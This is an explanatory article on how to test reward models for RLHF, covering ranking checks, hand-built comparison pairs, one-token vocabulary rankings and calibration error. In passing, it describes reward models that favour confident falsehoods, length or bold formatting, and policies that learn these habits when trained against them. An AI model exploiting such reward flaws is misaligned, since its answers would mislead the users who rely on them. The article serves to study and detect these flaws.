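# Judging reward models: ranking checks, calibration error and held-out accuracy

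## How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, where a higher score is meant to indicate a better answer. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write a formula for the quality of a piece of advice, a summary or a letter of condolence. But people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, so developers train the reward model on many such choices, and it can then score answers that no person has read.

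The best-known use of these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher. The quality of the reward model's scores limits how well this last step can work.

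### One comparison, from the annotator to the loss

A prompt asks, for example, how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and a language model writes two answers. The first recommends cold water and dish soap and warns against the tumble dryer. The second recommends a hot wash, which may set the stain. An annotator reads both and picks the first. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer are added to the training data as a preference pair.

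Projects collect comparisons in different ways. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the more helpful and honest of two possible answers at each turn. The crowdworkers also marked how strong their preference was, but the team dropped the comparisons with the weakest mark and treated all the others as equal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a faster procedure in which annotators ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, giving six to 36 pairs per ranking. Both procedures keep the direction of each choice but not its strength, so the pair about the shirt doesn't show whether the annotator found the second answer slightly worse or dreadful.

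Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number. This number is the score for an answer, computed from the prompt and the answer together. If the chosen answer's score, r(chosen), is currently 1.4 and the rejected answer's score, r(rejected), is 0.4, the score difference is 1.

Training needs a rule that connects this difference with the annotator's choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which also serves to rank sports teams. It gives every item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). A reward model's scores can be negative, so the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the chosen answer's strength and the result is

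P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the shirt, σ(1) is 0.73. Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, and that amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

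where log is the natural logarithm. The pair about the shirt contributes −log 0.73, or 0.31. Had the annotator picked the hot wash, the same two scores would have produced a loss of 1.31. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down, and the push is proportional to one minus the probability of the recorded choice: 0.27 at a difference of 1, and 0.05 at a difference of 3. It shrinks but never reaches zero.

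| Score difference | Probability that the chosen answer wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The difference between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring one is preferred, so each extra point multiplies those odds by about 2.7. Bai and colleagues equate one point with about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

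*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumptions that the formula requires. Every answer has a fixed true value for its prompt. Every annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards the two answers follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, 0.73 is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would pick the first answer. If the difference followed a normal distribution instead, the same reasoning would give a slightly different formula, so the exact shape of σ is partly a matter of convenience. The formula also cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

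Reward modelling also differs from sports in how few comparisons each item gets. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public chatbot ranking in which 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each model. An answer in a preference dataset typically takes part in only one. That is too few to score it by counting wins, so the reward model predicts the score from the answer's text, and only a test can show whether such predictions hold for new answers.

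### Why only differences within a prompt carry meaning

Adding 100 to both scores for the shirt makes them 101.4 and 100.4. The difference is still 1, so the probability (0.73) and the loss (0.31) don't change. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general version in *Direct Preference Optimization*: two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and equivalent reward functions imply the same preference probabilities. The added amount can therefore vary between prompts, such as 100 for the shirt and −7 for the next prompt.

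Equivalent reward functions lead to the same best policy under the usual RLHF objective because they give the same score differences between answers to the same prompt. For example, adding 100 points to the score of every possible answer to a prompt leaves those differences unchanged.

A score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better, at least when every training pair compares two answers to the same prompt. Bai and colleagues note that their scores have no direct meaning, and they work with the differences between them. Adding a constant to every score leaves those differences unchanged, and the InstructGPT team used this to make the scores of annotator-written answers average zero before reinforcement learning.

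It is easy to forget in practice that scores for different prompts are not directly comparable. Lambert describes a selection procedure with five prompts and four answers to each, in which the developer keeps the five highest-scoring answers overall for further training. In his example, two of these answers come from the third prompt and none from the fifth. Adding 1 to all four scores for the fifth prompt would change no preference probability between answers to the same prompt, but it would put all four of its answers in the top five and leave room for only one other. Taking the best answer for each prompt separately avoids the problem. Training on pairs of answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would give the scores a common zero point across prompts, but this is not the usual practice.

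### Order, gaps and probabilities

Suppose one prompt has three answers, A, B and C, and 100 annotators compare each pair. They prefer A to B 73 times, B to C 73 times, and A to C 88 times. Three reward models score the answers as follows.

| Scores of A, B, C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

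All three models put the answers in the same order, so they have the same pairwise accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. That accuracy is 78 per cent, or 234 of the 300 recorded choices. The second model's scores are three times the first's, so the gaps between them keep their proportions, but none of the probabilities is correct any longer. In the third model, B's score is almost level with A's, so a reader would take the two answers to be nearly equal, although the annotators did not.

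Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so measuring it requires the annotators' choices as well as the scores. If the annotators had preferred A to B 95 times in 100, the tripled scores, not the original ones, would have given the right probability for that pair.

The training loss does depend on the scale of the scores. On the 100 choices between A and B, the first model has an average loss of 0.58 and the model with tripled scores has 0.86. But this difference depends on having 100 annotators whose disagreement is recorded. With one label for each pair, a model that already has the pair in the recorded order can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the scores. The reward models trained for *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) went through their data five times and ended up ranking more than 99.3 per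 cent of the training pairs correctly. In the chat experiments, their training loss fell below 0.04, which corresponds to a typical probability of more than 0.96 for the chosen answer. These figures are evidence of very little beyond a good fit to the training labels. According to Lambert, most developers go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Because scale also varies arbitrarily from one reward model to another, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* normalises score gaps before comparing them.

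Large score differences are hard to estimate. A preference of 99 in 100 corresponds to a difference of 4.6, and one of 999 in 1,000 to 6.9. Telling these apart takes a great many annotators, so closely matched answers are safer for estimating score differences, as Sun and colleagues find.

Real reward models can also keep most of their ranking accuracy while their predicted probabilities change. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30 per cent of the labels in several preference datasets before training. The reward models trained on one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, kept between 93 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities on a separate benchmark moved closer to 0.5.

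Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to find the best answer only needs to rank answers correctly, and that true probabilities are a harder target than the job requires. Bai and colleagues also wanted calibration, because they planned to use the scores as the reward in training and hoped to tell from a given score how often people would prefer the resulting answers. There is little conflict between these positions, because correct ranking is enough for picking an answer while calibration helps with interpreting a score, and a developer may need to do both.

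### What the scores are for, and why the checks come first

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues most often used n = 16. This doesn't change the language model. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so the tripled scores in the table above would select the same answer.

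In RLHF, the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the usual objective, as Rafailov and colleagues write it, training maximises the policy's average score minus β times a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Because this penalty is subtracted from the average score, the scale of the scores can matter as well as their order.

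Training the policy against the reward model takes a lot of computation. Lambert describes proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, as involving four models: the policy, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a fourth that estimates future reward. The policy must also keep generating new answers throughout training. This training amplifies the reward model's mistakes because it moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, including those that score highly by mistake. Bai and colleagues trusted their reward model's scores on answers like those in the training data, but still found serious failures once the policy reached much higher scores.

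Checking the reward model beforehand takes little work by comparison. Developers keep some labelled comparisons out of training as a held-out set, used only for evaluation, and score each answer in it once. Lambert suggests that even 50 to 200 examples make a useful check while a developer is still tuning the training settings. How developers divide the data also matters. The InstructGPT team split theirs by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Bai and colleagues normally held out 5 per cent of their comparisons but raised this to 35 per cent to study calibration, which needs more data.

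Some recent reward models output more than a single score. Generative reward models write a judgement of the answers before giving a verdict, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains them partly on how closely their critiques match those of human annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the model predict a distribution over grades. Suppose one answer has a 60 per cent chance of grade 3 and a 40 per cent chance of grade 2, while its rival is equally likely to get 2 or 1. The first then wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the chance of a tie, which the method's formula does not count as a win for either answer. A written critique may help a person see why one answer came out ahead, and a spread of grades may show uncertainty, but tests are still needed to check whether the model picks the better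 answer and whether its predictions of 0.8 are correct about 80 times in 100.

Developers and researchers test a reward model in roughly four ways. They read answers in score order, or construct a few revealing pairs, and judge whether the ranking makes sense. They measure calibration, often as the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. They count how many held-out pairs the reward model ranks correctly. The most expensive test is to use the reward model to select a policy's answers or train the policy, then judge independently whether the answers are better.

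## Reading ranked answers and hand-built comparisons

A developer can start checking a reward model without collecting any labels. The developer has a language model write perhaps 30 answers to one prompt, scores them with the reward model, and sorts them from highest to lowest. Then somebody reads a few from the top, middle and bottom, and judges whether the order makes sense. The answers must all be to the same prompt, because scores for different prompts have no common zero point.

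For the wine-stained shirt, cold water and dish soap should rank near the top and the hot wash near the bottom. The most useful thing to find is a pattern that quality doesn't explain. If the five highest-scoring answers all run to six paragraphs with bold headings, while a correct two-sentence answer comes twentieth, the model may be rewarding length or formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers several such features and how to measure them by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that make text bold. Counting these across the whole list takes minutes and shows whether the pattern holds beyond the top five answers.

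Longer answers may also be better answers, so a count alone can't show whether the model rewards length itself. To test this, the reader can spread the two-sentence answer over six paragraphs with headings, without adding information, and score it again. If it jumps from twentieth place to second, the change in presentation caused the jump. *Reward Auditor* (2025) reports similar tests on 26 popular reward models, with significance tests to separate real effects from chance. Restyling the answers exposed more and larger weaknesses than altering the prompts did.

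If the developer plans to use best-of-n, the top-ranked answers deserve the closest reading, since users will see only the highest-scoring one. But they are a poor guide to typical answers. When Bai and colleagues published sample answers from their language model, they generated 17 per prompt, sorted them by score and printed the median one to avoid being accused of picking the best.

### Ranking every one-word answer

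A list of 30 answers covers only what the language model wrote. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) limited answers to a single token, which made it feasible to score every possible answer. A token is the unit language models read and write, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a scrap of program code. Ten open reward models each scored every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for the models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

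Two models from the same developer produced very different lists. The Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" first and "felicity" second. "Sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, also ranked near the top. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" close behind. At the bottom, the Gemma-based model had slurs and words for rape and murder, while the Llama-based model had mostly fragments of code.

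Names for groups of people also appeared at the bottom of each list. "Blacks" was among the lowest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based model, and "homosexuals" came second from last in the entire vocabulary of the Llama-based one. Christian and colleagues suspect the training data. If these groups come up mostly in unsafe or rejected answers, a reward model may learn to give the words themselves low scores. Consistent with this, a search over slightly longer answers found "Jews", next to a scrap of code, among the lowest-scoring answers to both the question about the greatest thing and a question about the worst thing. Low scores on both suggest that the word lowers the score whatever the question, though a low score on the second would be reasonable by itself.

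The same search found that formatting can raise a score. The Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" between bold markers 9.0, while the best single token scored 4.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 4.5 points means that 99 people in 100 would prefer the bolded answer, which is hard to believe.

Because the greatest thing ever is a matter of taste, Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings with a human one. It came from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs drawn from about 7,500 people, things and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, this means that a model and the users ordered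 roughly 65 per cent of pairs the same way, and two models 78 per cent. The users were volunteers who saw pictures as well as words, and nobody checked that they represented the wider public, so moderate disagreement doesn't prove that the models are at fault. It is harder to explain away the difference for "Black people", which came about 203rd for the users and 6,591st on average for the models.

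The contrast between "love" and "freedom" began as an impression from reading and was then tested on more words and models. The two models had the same developer and the same preference data, so the base model was a likely cause. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, took 263 words that experts had classified as expressing either agency (freedom, success, ability) or communion (love, family, friendship). They compared the words' ranks across ten reward models and 54 versions of the prompt. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized, with group averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

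The base models already differed in this way before any reward training. When the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again. It persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. Reading two lists had suggested the hypothesis, but establishing it required a word list fixed in advance and a controlled experiment.

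One-word answers are unusual inputs for a reward model that will mostly score paragraphs. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how these patterns interact with the rest of RLHF, where the policy's starting point and the penalty for moving away from it also affect the result.

### Pairs with a known order

Someone reading a list of answers ranked by a reward model has to judge what the right order would have been. Someone building a comparison by hand decides the right order first, either by writing a good answer and a bad one or by changing one thing in an existing answer.

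In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written earlier to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH). The model picked the better answer in 86 per cent of them. Another team had reported a mean score of 75 per cent for people on the same set. A histogram of the model's predictions showed three outliers, pairs on which the model was confidently wrong. In each, the better answer admitted ignorance, and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading.

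The worst of the three was a question about how US presidential elections work. The better answer apologized for not knowing and suggested trying Google. The worse one claimed to have already done the search and explained the Electoral College over two paragraphs. It said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250, "nearly all" of them, to win. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model strongly preferred the worse answer.

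Bai and colleagues point out that a researcher wrote this answer, whereas their model had trained only on answers written by language models, so the answer was probably unlike anything in the training data. The labels may also have contributed, because the team didn't expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Training on such choices does little to teach a reward model to distinguish a correct number of electors from a wrong one. The same model was close to calibrated on ordinary dialogues, so a developer who checked only those would have had no warning.

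A hand-built pair tests whether a reward model agrees with whoever decided the "known" order, and other people may disagree with that person. On 320 pairs from the test set, Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers chose the same answer only about 63 per cent of the time. Such disagreement hardly matters for the election example, since anyone can look up the number of electors, but it matters a good deal for pairs about tact or tone.

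Two further checks in the same paper compared distributions of scores. One used a few thousand conversations between people and an AI system, with each AI reply labeled harmful or not harmful. Bai and colleagues scored the first AI reply in each conversation, and the harmful ones scored significantly lower. This is encouraging because another group had collected the conversations. But the replies answered different messages, so differences in topic could explain part of the gap. Correctly ordered pairs of replies to the same message would have been stronger evidence.

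The other check tested for gender bias by having the reward model score short dialogues in which an assistant completes a sentence of the form "The CEO was a lady". The team combined 76 occupations with 12 matched pairs of terms, such as mother and father, in the present and past tense. They compared the score differences between matched terms with those between terms for the same gender, such as gentleman and boyfriend. Scores varied at least as much within a gender as between genders, and Bai and colleagues concluded that the model showed no substantial bias.

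That conclusion holds for large effects, but a small, consistent penalty for female terms could go unnoticed. "Gentleman" and "boyfriend" differ in ways unrelated to gender, so their scores can lie far apart, and this variation could obscure the penalty. A better test would check whether the differences between matched male and female terms average zero within each occupation. If occupations were pooled, a penalty for women as CEOs and another for men as nurses could cancel out.

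### Small edits to summaries

Changing one thing at a time gives a more precise test. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* with two OpenAI reward models, of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, that scored summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the higher score to the summary meant to be better.

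| Intended better summary | Intended worse summary | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same with people's roles reversed | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences shuffled | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| Title of the post | Title of another post from the same forum | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| Title of the post | The same title twice | 84.6 | 58.4 |
| Human-written summary of an embarrassing story | The same plus "What should I do?" | 34.3 | 74.5 |

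Both models were good at distinguishing who did what to whom. The larger model was much less reliable than the smaller one at rejecting a title that simply appeared twice, so greater size did not improve every result. The smaller model scored the summary with the pointless question higher about two-thirds of the time. These posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where writers aren't asking for advice. The model probably scored it higher because such questions are common, and appropriate, in summaries of posts from advice forums.

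Stiennon and colleagues also had annotators make small improvements to existing summaries, then asked other annotators to choose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. On average, the annotators preferred the edited version 85.6 per cent of the time, and the larger reward model almost matched them at 83.7 per cent. These figures come from the paper's appendix; its main text gives slightly different ones.

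When an edit made the summary longer, the reward model preferred the edited version 89.2 per cent of the time and people preferred it 88.6 per cent. When an edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version 66.0 per cent of the time and people 76.2 per cent. The averages imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary. With equal numbers of both kinds, the model would have averaged 77.6 per cent and people 82.4 per cent, a gap of nearly five points instead of two. The model's overall figure was high partly because annotators who improve a summary usually add something, and the model favoured additions anyway.

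### What twenty correct pairs prove

Suppose a developer builds 20 pairs and the reward model orders every one correctly. It is tempting to conclude that the model is almost always right. If its true accuracy is p, the probability of 20 correct answers in a row is p²⁰. This is 0.36 for an accuracy of 95 per cent and 0.12 for 90 per cent, so neither would make the result surprising. The 95 per cent lower bound is the accuracy at which the probability falls to 0.05:

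p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

A model that gets one pair in seven wrong could therefore still score perfectly on 20 pairs. One mistake in the 20 lowers the bound to 78 per cent. A bound of 95 per cent requires 59 correct pairs out of 59.

Even the figure of 86 per cent assumes that the developer drew the pairs at random from the comparisons that the reward model will face. Hand-built pairs are invented, and a reader of a sorted list chooses where to look and when to stop, so neither gives a random sample. Someone who expects a length bias will notice three long answers near the top and remember them. Someone who has spent a month training the model may read until the order looks sensible. Seeing the scores adds to the bias, because the reader knows which answer the model prefers and can usually find a reason to agree. Hiding the scores and shuffling the answers removes the bias that comes from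 seeing them, and takes almost no effort.

Authors also select examples, sometimes for good reasons. Stiennon and colleagues printed seven edited summaries to show that their reward model responded to small changes in meaning. They drew these at random, but only from very small edits that moved the score by more than 0.5. Six of the seven edits moved the score in the right direction. In the seventh, about a woman who smashes the writer's phone, the editor corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", but the score fell by 0.64. The examples show that changing one word can move the score, but not how often this happens, because the selection left out every edit that moved it by 0.5 or less.

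Easy contrasts cause a similar problem. Suppose 70 per cent of the pairs a reward model will score are easy, and it orders 99 per cent of those correctly but only 60 per cent of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 87 per cent. But if the developer writes 20 easy pairs and no hard ones, the model has an 82 per cent chance of ordering them all correctly. Comparing the top of a sorted list with the bottom has the same flaw. Those answers tend to differ the most, but best-of-n depends on the order of the first few.

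Reward models for robots show how much the choice of contrast can matter. They score video of a robot at work and are trained mainly on recordings of success rather than on human comparisons, so they are only loosely related to the models discussed so far. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them with human ratings of real robot attempts. On pick-and-place tasks, the models ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs as people did. On tool-use tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard, the figure was 52 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

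In one video, a robot has to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate. Some of the nuts land beside the plate, and two of the three models keep raising the reward frame by frame as this happens. In another, a robot lifts the lid off a bowl and knocks the bowl with it, which the instruction had expressly forbidden, and all three models give high rewards. The way one of these models was trained partly explains this. Its target for each frame of a successful recording was the fraction of the video that had elapsed, so it was trained to give rewards that rise with time. A popular check in this field tests whether rewards follow the order of the frames in expert videos, and a model that tracked only elapsed time would pass it.

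### Explaining a ranking after the fact

People can easily explain a ranking once they have seen it. A high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one usually differ in many ways, but a reader may pick one difference, such as a warmer tone or an added example, and say it explains the ranking.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations using the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o read pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked and named features that might account for each ranking. A rewriting step then added each feature to the losing answer, which should have raised its score, and removed it from the winning answer, which should have lowered it. Across three reward models, only 35 to 38 per cent of the explanations passed both tests, while 43 to 50 per cent passed each test on its own. If the rewriting had moved scores up or down at random, about half would have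 passed each test and a quarter would have passed both, assuming that passing depends only on the direction of the score change.

The rewriter may have caused some of the failures, since adding an example to an answer can also make it clumsy. The figures are also for GPT-4o, so they don't transfer directly to human readers. Still, they are a good reason to distrust untested explanations. Training an explainer on the results of these tests raised the share of explanations passing both, but only to between 38 and 48 per cent.

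### What reading adds to an average

Reading answers doesn't replace counting errors on a random sample, but it can show what the errors have in common, which a count doesn't. Suppose two reward models both choose correctly in 86 per cent of pairs, but the first makes its mistakes when the two answers are nearly equal, and the second makes them whenever a confident falsehood competes with an admission of ignorance. The second is much more dangerous to train a policy against. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal answers loses little quality, and those mistakes don't all favour the same habit. The second model consistently prefers confident falsehoods, so the policy can learn to produce them. People who chat with the finished policy may notice the habit too, but only after the developer has paid for the training.

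Knowing what kind of error a reward model makes also suggests how to correct it. He and colleagues collected features that raised scores without improving answers, rewrote rejected answers to include them, and trained the reward model further on the resulting pairs. The model then did better on tests of such weaknesses and kept most of its general ability to judge answers. Tian and colleagues tried to correct one of the robot models by adding examples of failure to its instructions. Written descriptions of what can go wrong barely helped, but videos of failed attempts improved accuracy on simple tasks by about 8 per cent. For pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10 per cent, but only when the examples also showed how far the reward should fall at each moment of a failure.

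## How the calibration of a reward model is measured

A score difference of 1 predicts that 73 people in 100 will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Testing this prediction takes many labelled pairs with similar score differences, because each pair records only which answer the annotator picked. Reading answers in score order can show whether the order makes sense, but not whether the prediction is right.

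### From score differences to one number

The developer scores both answers in every held-out pair and subtracts the lower score from the higher. The logistic function turns this difference into a probability, which is the model's confidence that the annotator preferred the higher-scoring answer. Confidence runs from 0.5, when the scores are equal, to almost 1. The developer then groups pairs with similar confidence into bins and calculates each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the annotator did prefer the higher-scoring answer.

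Suppose that 1,000 held-out pairs fall into three bins.

| Pairs | Score difference | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of pairs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 300 | 2.44 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.042 |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first point is almost on it, the second is slightly below, and the third is far below, because the model's confidence was 92 per cent but its accuracy was only 78 per cent. An accuracy of 78 per cent corresponds to a score difference of 1.27, so the score differences in this bin are about twice as large as they should be.

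The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

The sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of pairs in bin m, and n is the total. In the example,

ECE = 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.058.

The model's confidence is therefore off by almost six percentage points on average. Nearly three-quarters of this comes from the third bin, which the ECE alone doesn't show. The ECE also doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, since the formula ignores the sign of each gap. The weighting can also make a serious error look small. If the most confident bin held 30 of the 1,000 pairs instead of 300, its 14-point gap would add only 0.004 to the ECE. Shen and colleagues call the ECE the most common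 measure of miscalibration but acknowledge that it has drawbacks. A low ECE doesn't prove that a reward model is good, and the ECE is easy to miscalculate.

### When the chosen answer always comes first

Preference datasets usually store the chosen answer first and the rejected one second. The chosen answer wins every comparison by definition, so calibration can't be measured by comparing the outcome with the reward model's predicted probability that the chosen answer wins.

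In the example, the reward model agreed with the annotator on 216 of the 400 pairs in the least confident bin, so its probability for the chosen answer was 0.55 in those pairs and 0.45 in the other 184. The chosen answer is by definition the one the annotator picked, so the observed frequency is 100 per cent in every group. The resulting "ECE" is 0.41, which is one minus the average probability of the chosen answer. Tripling all the scores makes the model badly overconfident and raises the correctly calculated ECE from 0.058 to 0.188, but it lowers the incorrect figure to 0.37, so a developer who relied on that figure would pick the worse-calibrated model.

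Shen and colleagues described a slightly different form of this problem in 2024. They defined a bin's accuracy as the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, so every bin above 0.5 has an accuracy of 100 per cent. A reward model could then be perfectly calibrated only if it was always right and completely certain.

One fix is to use the larger of the two probabilities as the confidence, whichever answer it belongs to. The worked example did this by subtracting the lower score from the higher. Shen and colleagues credit this method to the only earlier study of reward model calibration they could find, although Anthropic's team had published a calibration curve in 2022.

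Their own fix is to enter each pair twice, once in each order, so the 1,000 pairs become 2,000 rows. The outcome is 1 if the first-listed answer was chosen and 0 if it was rejected.

| Predicted probability that the first-listed answer wins | Rows | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 300 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 0.34 |
| 0.45 | 400 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 400 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 0.66 |
| 0.92 | 300 | 0.78 |

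The two halves of the table mirror each other, and the ECE is still 0.058. The extra rows add no information, so any margin of error must still be based on the annotators' 1,000 choices, not 2,000.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, doubles its evaluation set in the same way. The resulting reliability diagram is unchanged by a half-turn about its centre, so an overconfident model's points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, and the line through them looks too flat. An underconfident model produces an S-shaped line.

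In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained reward models mainly on simulated robot tasks. They always stored the preferred recording second, so every label was 1, and they give this as the reason their reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. The half diagram loses no information if its horizontal axis shows the larger of the two probabilities, because the missing half would be a mirror image. The diagram would be meaningless if the axis showed the probability of the preferred recording, so a reader needs to know which probability is plotted.

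### Anthropic's calibration curve

Bai and colleagues studied calibration on about 140,000 comparisons, of which about 96,000 were about helpfulness. For the other 44,000, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two answers. The enlarged held-out set was 35 per cent of the total, or roughly 49,000 comparisons, which was enough to divide among many bins.

The team plotted accuracy against the score difference rather than the probability, and drew the line that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for comparison. This amounts to a reliability diagram with the horizontal axis stretched, which makes large differences easier to distinguish. Score differences of 4 and 6 are clearly separate, while the corresponding probabilities, 0.982 and 0.998, would nearly coincide.

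The model trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons followed the line very closely. The model trained and tested on both kinds was slightly under-confident, meaning annotators agreed with its ranking somewhat more often than its score differences implied.

These results leave out the comparisons that the team dropped because the preference was weak, which are probably the hardest to predict. If those comparisons made up a fifth of every bin before filtering and the choices in them were random, a bin with 80 per cent accuracy after filtering would have had 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 per cent before. A model calibrated on the filtered comparisons would then be overconfident on the full set.

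Bai and colleagues say the curve can be used to interpret scores during training only if the people judging the answers resemble the crowdworkers and the scores stay within the range that the calibration study covered. Training can push scores beyond that range.

Bai and colleagues also looked at pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised it. This could happen even if the model were well calibrated, because two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores, so the model would be less confident about them and should be right less often. Bai and colleagues list similar scores as one of three causes, along with the shortage of very good answers in the training data and the greater difficulty of telling them apart. A separate calibration curve for high-scoring pairs would show whether the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

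### How many bins, and how many pairs

The ECE also depends on choices unrelated to the reward model, such as the number of bins. Suppose one bin has a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.78, and another of the same size has a confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.84. Each has an error of 0.08. If the developer merges them, the combined bin has a confidence and an accuracy of 0.81, so its error is zero. Merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it, so using fewer bins can make a model look better calibrated.

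Doubling the dataset hides calibration errors in any bin centred on 0.5. Both copies of a pair fall into that bin, so its average prediction and observed frequency are exactly 0.5 whatever the annotators chose. With five equal bins between 0 and 1, this hides every error in predictions between 0.4 and 0.6. An even number of bins, such as the ten that Zhou and Biyik use, avoids the problem by putting a boundary at 0.5.

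Very narrow bins, by contrast, can inflate the ECE. When a bin holds few pairs, its accuracy usually differs from its confidence by chance, and the ECE counts the gap as error in either direction. If a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.70 on 100 pairs, the standard error of the observed accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 0.046, and the average size of the gap is about 0.037. With 1,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins between 0.5 and 1, the model would have an ECE of about 0.03. With 10,000 pairs, it would be about 0.01. ECEs from test sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

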